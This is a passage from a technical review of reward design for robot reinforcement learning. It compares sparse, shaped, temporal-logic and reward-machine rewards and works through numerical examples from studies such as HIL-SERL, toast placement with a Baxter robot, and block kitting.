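| 4 | Per block | 91% | 73% | 0% |
| 5 | Per block | 49% | 50% | Not reported |
| 6 | Per block | 4% | 32% | Not reported |

Hindsight replay without demonstrations scored 0% even with two blocks. Demonstrations were enough for two placements, but three required either special starting states or a reward for each sub-goal. The per-block reward is a simple hand-designed reward for partial progress. It has no distances or weights to tune, but some policies again lingered, stopping partway up the tower because trying to place another block risked knocking down those already in place.

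The results for tall towers are uncertain, since computing limits allowed only two runs each for four and five blocks and one for six. Collecting the demonstrations also took some skill. The researchers discarded more than half of their recordings because they knocked over the tower while releasing a block.

### Success classifiers and human corrections

On a physical robot, the program also needs a way to detect success. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a classifier to do this from camera images. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns a task in three steps:

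1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The classifier learns to tell them apart and from then on provides the reward.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches, holding a 3D mouse. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over for a few steps and then lets it continue. The operator steps in often at first and less as the robot improves.

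The tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt over pulleys and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Each of the 12 policies succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. Most had trained for 1 to 2.5 hours, though the timing belt took 6. Policies trained to imitate people, usually with as many demonstrations and corrections, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average.

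On three of the tasks, the researchers tested how much the human help mattered:

| Task | Demonstrations and corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last column shows that the sparse reward was useless on its own. The corrections mattered most for the dashboard task, where two arms have to grasp a panel, lift it together and line up several pins with their holes. A single policy learned all of these ordered steps from a test of the final result. Another policy learned to pick up a USB plug, insert it and let go.

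For longer tasks, the engineers divided the work themselves. They trained four policies for the motherboard and three for an IKEA shelf, gave each policy its own test of success, and scripted the movements between them. The robot assembled the whole shelf in all ten trials, with up to two attempts at each part. Because of this division, the robot never had to discover the order of the parts, and no policy had to learn from a reward that came several parts later.

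Luo, Xu and colleagues chose a sparse reward because they consider shaping time-consuming and, for some complex tasks, infeasible. Their 12 policies took just under 24 hours of robot time in total, while the reward for ManiSkill's cabinet doors took over a month to design, though that reward covered 82 doors and each of these policies does only one job. A new product would need new images, demonstrations and hours of supervision, but no reward formula. The researchers kept one hand-set term, a small penalty for opening or closing the gripper, to discourage needless movements.

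The classifier can also make mistakes. The researchers' classifier was usually more than 95% accurate on test images, but it has to classify every step of an attempt. If it wrongly labeled 1% of images as successes, and the errors were independent, it would do so at least once in 63% of 100-step attempts. A robot could learn to produce images that the classifier labels as successes without doing the task. The researchers guarded against this by collecting more examples of whatever the classifier had mislabeled.

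More recent work tries to reduce the labour. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* replaces the trained classifier with an existing vision-language model, which answers questions about images and can judge success without further training. *ReF-HIL* (2026) keeps the human operator and starts from 20 demonstrations on each of five physical tasks. It measures how often the operator intervenes and how often the robot succeeds, and compares both with HIL-SERL.

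### Fine-tuning pretrained models on success alone

By 2025, engineers could often start with a robot that already succeeded some of the time. They could use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model first learns from recordings of many tasks, and engineers then train it further (fine-tune it) on the task they care about.

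Occasional successes are essential for algorithms such as GRPO, which make a group of attempts at the same task and favour the actions from attempts that scored above average. With eight attempts per group, a model that succeeds 11.9% of the time will succeed at least once in 64% of groups, while one that succeeds 1% of the time will do so in only 8%.

*RLinf-VLA* (2025) started with a model that completed 11.9% of the longer tasks in LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model completed 93.6% of them. Its success rate over all the LIBERO tasks rose from 42.1% to 98.1%.

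*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) used only the outcome of each attempt as the reward. A model trained on one demonstration of each of the longer LIBERO tasks succeeded 17.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.7%, compared with 86.5% for imitation of the full set of demonstrations. It therefore replaced most of the demonstrations, but not the pretraining. In a task that involved moving a can to a pot, the model had learned to grasp the can but switched to pushing it during reinforcement learning. A hand-designed reward with a grasping term would have discouraged pushing.

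Harder tasks have seen smaller gains. *Z-1* (2026) raised the average success rate on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from 67.4% to 80.6%, but carrying objects over longer distances and recovering from mistakes partway through a task remained difficult. Long ordered tasks require both abilities. In *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the SimpleVLA-RL method did poorly at folding shirts, and its training sometimes became unstable. However, SimpleVLA-RL doesn't officially support the type of model used in the experiment, so this wasn't a fair test of success-only rewards.

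Rewarding only success may not be enough, even for a pretrained model. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine fine-tuned a policy pretrained on over 60,000 recorded attempts. A physical arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, and a person signalled each success. With this signal as the only reward, the robot failed to improve at the pot and drawer tasks. When they added a dense reward, learned by comparing earlier successes with earlier failures, its success rate passed 80% on all three tasks.

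A larger pretrained model reached a 90% success rate on four simulated tasks with the success-only reward, but it took about twice as many steps as with the added dense reward. The model already succeeded at these tasks 10% to 30% of the time before fine-tuning. These results support dense rewards but not hand design, because a program produced the dense reward from the robot's own attempts.

If the starting policy rarely succeeds, the engineer can also change how it explores. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) gives a model a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and varies the written instruction. A robot that fails when told to "open the drawer" might succeed when told to "pull the handle toward you". The reward is the same for either wording, so the engineer doesn't have to decide how much reward to give for pulling the handle.

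*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) combines demonstrations, the robot's own experience and human corrections. It trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will turn out and uses the predictions to mark actions as better or worse than expected. The robot therefore gets feedback during the attempt without anyone writing distance terms into the reward.

All these methods still require work before training starts. Someone has to record the pretraining data and demonstrations, and provide either a simulator that can detect success or a person who can reset the scene and judge the result. Much of this work is already done for a laboratory that has a suitable model, but not for one training a new type of robot from scratch.

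### What shaping still offers

Shaping makes most sense when the robot starts with no useful policy and nobody is available to demonstrate or correct. An engineer can then write a reward that roughly measures progress and train the policy in simulation. In the experiments by Vasan and colleagues, the −1 reward produced the best policies, but learning was fastest with the distance reward. That speed matters if the training budget is small and an adequate policy is enough.

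Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) also gave a mathematical argument for how guidance saves time, in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. They noted that even a good general exploration method may have to visit every state at least once. They studied the algorithm UCBVI, which gives each action a bonus that shrinks the more often the learner tries it. They supplied it with a rough estimate $\tilde V(s)$ of the highest return obtainable from each state, and assumed that the true value $V^*(s)$ is never more than β times the estimate.

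The modified algorithm makes the exploration bonus smaller where the estimate is low, and never lets its own prediction for a state exceed $\beta\tilde V(s)$. It can then stop trying an action *a* once even this optimistic figure is too low:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \beta\tilde V(s')\big] < V^*(s)$$

Suppose the learner is at a fork in a maze. The right-hand path leads to a return of 0.8, and the estimate for the left-hand path is 0.4. If β is 1.5, the left-hand path can't be worth more than 0.6, so the learner can ignore it and everything beyond it. If β is 2.5, the left-hand path could be worth up to 1.0, so the learner has to explore it.

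Gupta and colleagues proved that, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the average return the learner loses per episode while exploring is at most proportional to $\sqrt{S/T}$, where *S* is the number of states that remain after this pruning and *T* is the number of episodes. Halving the number of states therefore halves the number of episodes needed to reach the same limit. The learner still ends up with the best policy.

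In their simulated mazes, guidance helped most when half the maze led nowhere useful, and much less in a single corridor with no wrong turns. Estimates with a β of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but very inaccurate ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal. The researchers made these estimates by solving each maze and multiplying the true values by random factors. An engineer writing a reward for a new robot task has no solution to start from and can't easily tell how large β is. The proof applies to an algorithm that uses the estimate to direct exploration, not to the usual practice of adding hand-picked terms to the reward.

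An engineer can also use a shaped reward early in training and a sparser one later. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* with a simulated arm that had to lift a block. The program estimated the block's position from a camera image, with an average error of about 1.4 cm, so the dense reward, which was based on distance, was slightly wrong at every step. The arm succeeded 65% of the time with the dense reward and 60% with the sparser one. Switching from the dense reward to the sparser one partway through training gave a success rate of 99%, as good as with a dense reward calculated from the block's true position.

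The sparser reward in this experiment also gave the robot credit for touching and grasping the block, so it wasn't strictly sparse. In a simpler reaching task, where the sparse reward depended only on success, the success rate with that reward fell from 95% to 33% when the researchers turned the camera 10° out of alignment, while the combined method stayed at 100%. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

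Some work on pretrained models still mixes the two kinds of reward. *Explicit Kinematic Guidance from Analytic Concepts for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines the reward as

$$r = \alpha I + (1-\alpha)\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where *I* is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and the φ<sub>*i*</sub> are additional reward terms with weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. Setting α to 1 leaves only the success test. With any lower value, the engineer has to choose the weights again.

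## Rewards generated from temporal logic formulas

A shaped reward needs weights because it adds its terms together, so doing well on one term can make up for failing on another. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) proposed a reward without such a sum. The engineer writes a formula that states what the robot must do, in what order, and what it must avoid. Fixed rules then score the robot's behavior against the formula, giving a positive number if the robot satisfied it and a negative number if it didn't.

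Truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) is a language designed for these formulas. Time limits are optional in TLTL, whereas signal temporal logic, the closest existing language, requires one in every statement about the future. To have a robot put a beer in a fridge, an engineer using signal temporal logic would have to specify how long it may take to open the door, place the beer and close the door. If one of these limits were too short for the robot's motors, no policy could satisfy the formula.

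### How a formula becomes a reward

The simplest TLTL formula is a predicate, which compares a measured quantity with a constant, as in "the distance to the goal is less than 0.2." Its robustness is the margin by which it holds, so a distance of 0.1 gives a robustness of 0.1 and a distance of 0.5 gives −0.3.

Longer formulas combine predicates, and each way of combining them has a rule for robustness:

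| Formula | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A is false | Minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | Both hold | The smaller of the two |
| A or B | At least one holds | The larger of the two |
| always A | A holds at every step | The smallest value over all steps |
| eventually A | A holds at some step | The largest value over all steps |
| A until B | B happens, and A holds at every step before it | For each step, the smaller of B's value there and A's lowest value before it; then the largest of these |
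| A then B | B happens, and A has held at least once before it | The same, with A's highest earlier value instead of its lowest |

Suppose an arm must eventually come within 0.2 of a goal and always stay clear of an obstacle. It makes three steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| 0.2 minus distance | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 | Largest: 0.1 |
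| Clearance from obstacle | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.4 | Smallest: 0.05 |

The formula joins the two conditions with "and", so the robustness is min(0.1, 0.05) = 0.05. The arm satisfied the formula. To score higher, it has to pass farther from the obstacle at step 2. A clearance of 0.08 there would raise the robustness to 0.08, while stopping exactly on the goal would leave it at 0.05.

If the arm had instead penetrated the obstacle by 0.02, the robustness would be −0.02 however close the arm came to the goal. With a weighted sum, getting closer to the goal could outweigh the same collision if the weight on goal distance were large enough.

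The "until" operator is useful for timing. Suppose a gripper must stay closed until the hand reaches a slot, and the hand's margins for being in the slot are −0.4, −0.1 and 0.05 over three steps. If the gripper is closed by margins of 0.3 and 0.2 on the first two steps, the robustness is 0.05. If it opens one step early, so that its second margin is −0.2, the robustness drops to −0.1. Robustness is the largest of three candidate values, one for each step, and the largest now comes from step 2, when the gripper had stayed closed long enough but the hand was still 0.1 short of the slot.

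### One goal and three goals on a simulated arm

Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated three-joint arm that moves in a plane. The policy sets each joint's speed, and the simulator adds random noise.

In the first task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. With *d* for the distance to the goal, *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the distances to the obstacles, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ for their radii, the formula is

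$$\Diamond\Box(d<0.2)\ \wedge\ \Box(d_1>R_1\ \wedge\ d_2>R_2)$$

The diamond means "eventually", the square means "always", and ∧ means "and". In an episode of fixed length, "eventually always at the goal" is equivalent to being at the goal on the last step.

The second task had three goals to visit in order and three obstacles. Its formula has five parts:

- Visit goal 1, then goal 2, then goal 3.
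- Don't visit goal 2 or 3 until goal 1.
- Don't visit goal 3 until goal 2.
- After visiting a goal, never be in it again from the next step onwards.
- Always stay clear of the obstacles.

For each task, the researchers also wrote two rewards by hand:

| | One goal | Three ordered goals |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete reward | 5 at the goal, −2 inside an obstacle, otherwise 0 | 5 for goals in the right order, −5 for the wrong order, −2 inside an obstacle, otherwise 0 |
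| Continuous reward | −*c*₁ × distance to the goal, + *c*₂ × distances to the obstacles | −*c*₁ × distance to the next goal, + *c*₂ × distances to the other goals, + *c*₃ × distances to the obstacles |
| Length of episode | 200 steps | 500 steps |
| Training | 200 iterations | 500 iterations |

The discrete reward is close to a sparse one, apart from its penalties. The continuous reward is an ordinary weighted sum. The researchers ran a grid search over its weights, trained every combination with four random seeds, and reported the best result. The paper's text gives 30 episodes per iteration, but a figure caption gives 20. Depending on which number is correct, a run took 1.2 million or 0.8 million steps with one goal, and 7.5 million or 5 million with three.

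Robustness depends on the whole episode, so the robot gets a single reward at the end. The training algorithm, relative entropy policy search, can learn from this single reward. It runs a batch of episodes, weights each one by exp(*R*/η), where *R* is the episode's reward and η is a scale that the algorithm calculates, and moves the policy towards the weighted average. If three episodes have robustness −0.5, −0.3 and 0.05 and η is 0.2, they get 5%, 14% and 81% of the weight.

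The policy had separate settings for each time step, so it could move differently at the same place early and late in an episode. This let it visit goals in order without a record of those it had already visited. The three-goal hand-designed rewards needed such a record, which the program kept.

The well-tuned continuous reward did about as well as the logic reward with one goal, but it fell well behind with three ordered goals, where the discrete reward produced no useful policy. Li and colleagues also trained policies on the hand-designed rewards with a version of the algorithm that uses the reward from each step, which usually reduces noise in training, but this helped only slightly.

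### Placing toast with a Baxter robot

The physical test used a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. One of its arms had to put a piece of bread in a toaster. The policy controlled the speeds of seven joints and the gripper's opening, so the robot had to learn both where to move and when to let go. The formula required it to:

- never touch the table or the toaster,
- eventually bring its hand to the slot,
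- keep the gripper closed until the hand is at the slot, and
- keep the gripper open from the step after that.

The hand-designed reward covered the same requirements, except for avoiding the table, with three weights:

$$r = -c_1 d_{\text{slot}} + c_2 d_{\text{toaster}} - c_3 \times \begin{cases} p & \text{hand has not yet been within 3 cm of the slot} \\ 100-p & \text{hand has been within 3 cm of the slot} \end{cases}$$

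Here *d* is the distance from the hand to the slot or to the centre of the toaster, and *p* is the gripper's position, from 0 (closed) to 100 (open). The researchers tuned the weights by hand and reported the best outcome, because an exhaustive search on a physical robot would have taken too long.

The researchers removed the toaster during training and let the arm pass through the space where the toaster had stood, with a penalty that increased the deeper the arm went. Training with each reward ran for 80 iterations of ten episodes. At about six seconds per episode, that is 80 minutes of movement per reward, not counting resets.

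The policy trained on the logic reward placed the toast in all ten trials. The policy trained on the hand-designed reward failed to learn the task because it never got the gripper timing right. Li and colleagues don't give a success count for it.

They blame the weights, because if *c*₁ is much larger than the other two, the robot concentrates on reaching the slot and neglects the gripper and the toaster. The sum also rewards distance from the toaster at every step, although this distance matters only when the hand is about to hit it. Robustness counts only the condition with the lowest value at any moment, so training focuses on the condition the robot currently meets least well.

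The formulas also suggest a more specific reason. When the hand comes within 3 cm of the slot, the hand-designed reward starts penalising a closed gripper by 100*c*₃ per step. If the gripper takes five steps to open and is half open on average over those steps, the robot loses about 250*c*₃. Moving from 3 cm away to the centre of the slot earns at most 0.03*c*₁ per step, or 1.5*c*₁ over 50 steps. Leaving the toaster term aside, going in therefore increases the total reward only if *c*₁ is more than about 170 times *c*₃. Below that ratio, the best policy is to hover just outside with the gripper closed.

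The logic reward has no such drop. If the gripper stays closed throughout, hovering 3 cm outside the slot has a robustness of −0.03. Entering the slot by 1 cm has a robustness of −0.01, provided the other conditions have larger margins. The robot therefore gets credit for reaching the slot before it has learned to open its gripper there.

### How fair the comparison was

In the arm experiments, the learning curves show robustness for every reward. For policies trained on the hand-designed rewards, the researchers calculated the robustness of the trajectories under the formula. They did this because returns from different rewards are on different scales, and because positive robustness guarantees that the robot did the task. But only the policies trained on robustness were scored on the same measure they were trained on.

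Average robustness can also rank policies in the wrong order. A policy that succeeds nine times out of ten with a margin of 0.05 and fails once by −2 averages −0.155, which is worse than the −0.01 average of a policy that always fails by 0.01. For a similar reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) trains for the probability of success instead of the expected robustness. A success rate would also have been a fairer score for the arm experiments.

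The three-goal formula makes the problem worse. Its fourth part was meant to stop the arm from revisiting goals, but taken literally, it requires the arm to leave each goal one step after entering. An arm that crosses a goal in three steps, at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05 inside the edge, scores −0.05 on this part. An arm that is inside the goal for only one step, 0.05 from the edge, scores at least 0.05 if it is at least 0.05 outside on all other steps. The continuous reward doesn't require such brief visits, so some policies trained with it may have scored badly for visits that most engineers would accept, and the published curves don't show how many.

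The continuous reward was also a weak baseline. Suppose the three goals are 1 apart, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 1, and the obstacles are far enough away to ignore. Just outside the first goal, the arm receives about −0.2 + 2 = 1.8 per step. When it enters, the target switches to the second goal and the reward drops to about −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. Approaching the second goal raises the reward back to 1.8 at most. The arm therefore gains nothing by going past the first goal, whatever positive weights are used. Designers of staged rewards avoid this problem by giving larger rewards in later stages, as in the cabinet and cube-stacking tasks. The experiment therefore shows that the formula outperformed this particular sum, but gives little evidence of how it would compare with a well-staged reward.

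In every comparison, the same team wrote both rewards and was arguing for one of them. On the arm, the grid search gave the hand-designed reward a fair test, but only within its chosen form. On the Baxter, the team tuned that reward by hand, and more tuning might have produced weights that worked.

The toast trials are the best evidence for the logic reward because the researchers could see whether the bread went into the toaster, without relying on robustness. Ten successes are a small sample, since a policy that works 74% of the time would succeed every time in about one in 20 sets of ten trials. The trials also tested only one policy, so they don't show how often training would produce one as good.

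More recently, *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) addresses the scoring problem by comparing the two kinds of reward by success rate, with six seeds and 1,000 test episodes per policy. Success still meant satisfying the formula, but satisfying it by a larger margin did not raise the score. In one task, a small simulated drone had to wait in region A for 0.6 seconds, enter region Q within the next two seconds and then return home, without entering Q early. Under the same training procedure, policies trained with the logic reward succeeded in 88% of episodes, and those trained with a dense reward in 45%. Results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 20 and 33 percentage points respectively.

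In a simpler drone task, a signal told the drone which of two regions to avoid at first and then enter. The gap here was only 72% to 66%. TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model of the robot's movements and plans with it, reached 74% with the dense reward. As in the arm experiments, the logic reward had its clearest advantage when order mattered. However, Zheng and colleagues developed their dense rewards with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so this didn't test hand-written rewards.

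### The manual work that remains

A formula still has constants to set, although it has no weights. The toast formula describes the table, the toaster and the slot as boxes, each with six limits, and adds limits on the hand's orientation and two thresholds for the gripper. That is more than 20 numbers, compared with three weights and a 3 cm threshold in the hand-designed reward. An engineer can measure most of these numbers, unlike the right value of *c*₂, so they are easier to set.

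The gripper thresholds need more thought because they can't be far apart. The formula requires the gripper to be closed before the hand reaches the slot and open from the step after, so the gripper has two steps, or about a tenth of a second, to pass from one threshold to the other.

Engineers also have to put the predicates on comparable scales. Suppose a formula says that eventually the hand must be in the slot with the gripper open. The hand is 0.3 metres away, which gives −0.3, and the gripper is 80 units short of its threshold, which gives −80. The minimum is −80, and moving the hand all the way to the slot doesn't change it. The robot would have to open its gripper almost to its threshold before it got any credit for approaching the slot. Dividing the gripper's margin by 1,000 would make the distance the lower value instead.

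Li and colleagues adjusted the gripper's scale by hand and proposed automating this in future work. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) includes normalisation in the definition of robustness to make signals with different units easier to compare.

A scale factor acts partly like a weight, because it affects which condition the robot improves first. But a badly chosen scale factor does less harm than a badly chosen weight, which can make a failure score higher than a success. Multiplying a predicate's margin by a positive number never changes the margin's sign, so every successful trajectory still has positive robustness and every failed one still has negative robustness.

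This protection covers only what the formula specifies, and the rule about leaving goals shows that a formula can specify something its writer didn't intend. People can also make mistakes when they write out the reward themselves. The printed reward for the toast task uses the larger of the clearances from the table and the toaster, but the rules call for the smaller. If the training program had done the same, a hand inside the toaster would have counted as safe because it was clear of the table. This is probably a misprint, and software that applies the rules directly wouldn't make that mistake.

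### When a minimum hides progress

Taking the minimum focuses training on the worst condition but hides progress on the others. Suppose a robot must satisfy four conditions, each with a value of −1. If it improves three of them to 0.5, the robustness is still −1, so the reward doesn't reflect the improvement.

*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls this the shadowing problem. It gets worse with longer episodes because "always" also takes a minimum over time. In the three-goal arm task, the obstacle condition covers three clearances at each of 500 steps, and only the lowest of these 1,500 values can affect the reward. *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) adds that the reward's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, changes abruptly when a different condition's value becomes the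 lowest, which hinders algorithms that follow the gradient.

One remedy is to replace the minimum with an average that favours the low values. When at least one condition fails, the version by Varnai and Dimarogonas is

$$A = \frac{\sum_i m\,e^{z_i}\,e^{\nu z_i}}{\sum_i e^{\nu z_i}}, \qquad z_i = \frac{\rho_i - m}{m}$$

where the ρ<sub>*i*</sub> are the values of the conditions, *m* is the lowest of them, and ν controls how closely the result follows the minimum. They used ν = 3. Two conditions at −1 still give −1, but improving one of them to −0.5 raises the result to about −0.93, while the minimum stays at −1. The result is negative whenever a condition fails, so its sign remains reliable. It isn't perfect, since improving the second condition much further brings the result back down towards −1. The paper proves that any measure with the properties its designers wanted must behave this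 way.

They tested it on a simulated point robot that had to keep visiting two regions, each at least once every four seconds. Among successful runs, the new measure satisfied the formula 20% to 25% sooner than the ordinary minimum. But without guidance towards the right route, it found a feasible solution in only 15 of 25 runs, compared with 21 for the minimum. The other runs settled on a route that the robot was too slow to follow. A third measure, from *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), found a feasible solution in 12 runs. With a slight initial push in the right direction, both the minimum and the new measure succeeded every time. More feedback on partial progress therefore sped up learning but made it easier to settle on the wrong route, as can happen with a hand-designed reward.

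Another approach smooths the minimum so that several conditions affect it at once. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used

$$\min(x_1,\dots,x_n) \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_i e^{-\beta x_i}$$

With β = 9 and the values 0.1 and 0.05 from the three-step example, the smoothed minimum rises by 61% of any small improvement in clearance and 39% of any small improvement in goal distance. With the ordinary minimum, these shares would be 100% and 0%. However, the smoothed minimum is −0.005, even though the arm satisfied both conditions. Raising β to 50 gives 0.048, close to the true minimum of 0.05, but reduces the share for goal distance to 8%.

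Li, Ma and Belta tried this on a simulated car, with the same kinds of task as for the arm. Their new algorithm did about as well as the earlier one when there was one goal, and learned faster and better when there were three ordered goals. The two algorithms differed in more than the smoothing, so smoothing may not explain all of the improvement. They again used robustness as the score.

Smoothing doesn't solve the problem for long tasks. Zheng and colleagues report that the feedback from a smoothed formula still concentrates on a few critical steps. They trained 64 policies at once, sharing improvements among them and using a separate term to keep their behaviour different. When they trained a single policy on the same logic reward, its success rate on the drone's ordered task was 0%, compared with 88% when they trained all 64.

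Some researchers have gone back to adding reward terms by hand. In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) report a 12% success rate on a set of simulated navigation tasks with robustness as the only reward. The rate rose to 89% when they added weighted terms for distance, completed sub-goals and broken constraints.

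## Rewards built from task automata and ranked requirements

A robustness score rates a whole episode, so it can't show a robot in the middle of a task which step comes next. Software can provide this information by turning the formula into an automaton, a set of stages with rules for moving from one to the next. The automaton tracks progress, which an engineer would otherwise have to write code for, and it can give a reward at every step.

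### A reward machine with three states

A reward machine is an automaton with a reward function attached to each of its states. For the earlier task of opening a drawer, looking inside and closing it again, three states are enough:

| State | Reward at each step | Rule for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| A: hasn't looked yet | Increase in the drawer's opening | When the camera sees inside, go to B |
| B: has looked | Decrease in the drawer's opening, plus 1 for shutting it | When the drawer is shut, go to C |
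| C: finished | None, because the episode ends | None |

In general, when the machine is in state *u* and the robot's action *a* changes the world from *s* to *s′*, the robot receives the reward $\rho_u(s,a,s')$ and the machine moves to state $\delta(u,s')$. Pulling the drawer from 40% to 50% open gives a reward of 0.1 in state A and −0.1 in state B, although the movement and the sensor readings are the same.

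The policy receives *u* as an extra input, so a robot facing a half-open drawer can tell whether to pull or push. The reward also depends only on the combined state (*s*, *u*), the action and the next combined state, so ordinary training algorithms work again. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes this extra input as the minimal memory that such a task needs.

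Because the program has access to the machine's rules, it can also reuse experience. After recording a pull on the drawer in state A, it can calculate the reward for the same pull in state B and train on both versions. Camacho and colleagues point out that this helps most when the robot can be in the same physical situation in several machine states, as it can here.

### Stacking and kitting blocks

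Camacho and colleagues tested whether the reward or the extra input from a reward machine helps a robot learn. They gave a simulated arm two tasks. Stacking meant putting one red block on top of another, which takes one pick and one place. Kitting meant putting each of three coloured blocks on its own plate, which takes six actions.

The robot's input was a 320 by 160 pixel image of the table from above. Each action was a complete pick or place at one pixel, so the robot had 102,400 possible actions. A depth camera supplied the height.

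The researchers programmed detectors for facts such as whether the gripper was holding the red block and whether the green block was on its plate. Each combination of these facts was a state in the automaton. Software then built a graph from demonstrations, joining two states whenever one directly followed the other.

The graph also supplied the shaping. A state that is *n* actions from the goal has a potential of γ<sup>*n*</sup>. If γ is 0.9, a state two actions away has a potential of 0.81, and potential-based shaping gives these rewards:

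- Moving one action closer earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.
- Staying at the same distance earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081.
- Moving one action further away earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154.

The researchers set the potential at the goal so that the last correct action, like the earlier ones, earns a reward of 0. Every other action earns a negative reward. They did not have to tune any weights, because the graph and the discount factor determine the rewards.

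They compared four variants of one learner, a deep Q-learning network:

| Variant | Reward | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 at the goal | Image |
| Shaping only | From the machine | Image |
| State only | 1 at the goal | Image and machine state |
| Both | From the machine | Image and machine state |

On average over ten experiments, the shaping-only learner did much better than the plain one. The machine's state on its own helped with stacking but not with kitting, where the reward comes only after six correct actions. The learner with both did best by a wide margin, reaching an acceptable success rate after about 200 training steps (one per episode), compared with 1,500 for shaping alone. The difference may be smaller than this, because the paper's conclusion says only that the combined learner sometimes needed fewer than 2,000 steps.

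The shaping-only learner was slow because it confused picking with placing. The robot should pick up a block when both are on the table, and place the block it is holding when only one is on the table. In both cases, it should aim for a red block. The network learned where to aim, but it gave picking and placing similar values.

This can happen with the numbers above. With two blocks on the table, picking is worth 0 and placing −0.081. With one block left, placing is worth 0 and picking 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. If the network can't tell these situations apart and sees each half the time, it learns the averages, −0.045 for picking and −0.041 for placing. The reward is right in both situations, but the network has almost no basis for choosing between picking and placing.

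This robot could see everything it needed in the image, unlike the one that had to look in the drawer. The same type of network easily learned to sort images into machine states when trained only for that, but it struggled to learn the stage of the task and the value of each action at once. Giving it the machine's state left only the action values to learn.

All four learners also trained on demonstrations, which made up half of every batch in the main comparison. About ten stacking demonstrations significantly improved the combined learner, and its performance peaked at about 100. Without demonstrations, the state-only learner did best, although its results varied a lot. The machine's shaping therefore worked best when combined with demonstrations.

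The shaping also depended on such large actions. If the robot had to control its joints step by step, reaching a block might take 50 actions within one machine state. With a discount of 0.99 and one transition left to the goal, each action would earn −0.0099, whether the hand moved towards the block or away. An engineer would have to add distance terms or find another way to guide the robot between transitions. Camacho and colleagues didn't compare their shaping with a hand-designed reward, so the experiment doesn't show which would have trained the robot faster.

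### Cooking and serving hot dogs

An automaton can guide a robot within a stage if each transition rule comes with a measure of how close the robot is to satisfying it. Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) used this method in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* to train two robots to make and serve hot dogs. A Jaco arm had to turn on the grill, cook a sausage, put it in a bun, add ketchup and turn off the grill. A Baxter had to serve the hot dog once it was ready and a customer had arrived.

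The researchers described both tasks in truncated linear temporal logic, the language used for the toast experiment, and software converted each formula into an automaton with a condition on every edge. At each step, the reward is the robustness of the condition closest to being satisfied among the edges that leave the current state and don't lead to failure.

For example, a robot may have to visit region A or B and then region C. If each region has a radius of 0.2, and the robot is 1.0 from the centre of A and 0.6 from the centre of B, the margins (radius minus distance) are −0.8 and −0.4. The reward is the larger margin, −0.4, which guides the robot to B. When the robot arrives, the automaton changes state and the reward depends on the distance to C.

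The reward ignores conditions outside the robot's control, such as whether a customer is present. If the next transition depends only on such conditions, the robot loses reward for moving, so it learns to wait.

This reward needs no weights, but it can still make a robot linger. A robot that hovers 0.01 outside region B loses only 0.01 per step, or 1 point in 100 steps. If it enters B when C is 1.0 away, its reward drops to about −0.8. It would then lose 8 points on a 20-step trip to C averaging −0.4 per step. The formula has no bonus for changing state or finishing, so hovering would give the higher return. The trained robots completed their tasks, but the researchers call the reward greedy and suggest potential-based rewards for automata with loops.

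The researchers trained both robots in simulation, for six hours on cooking and three on serving. Each episode began in a random state of the automaton, so the robots could practise late stages before mastering the early ones. The policies output a path for the hand instead of joint movements, which let the researchers use them on the physical robots without further training.

They also tested two additions. One was a safety filter, which changes the robot's action as little as necessary to keep it away from forbidden conditions. The other was a set of general facts, such as that a gripper can't be open and closed at once, which let the software delete impossible edges. The four training variants were the automaton alone, with each addition separately, and with both. All had the same training time and settings.

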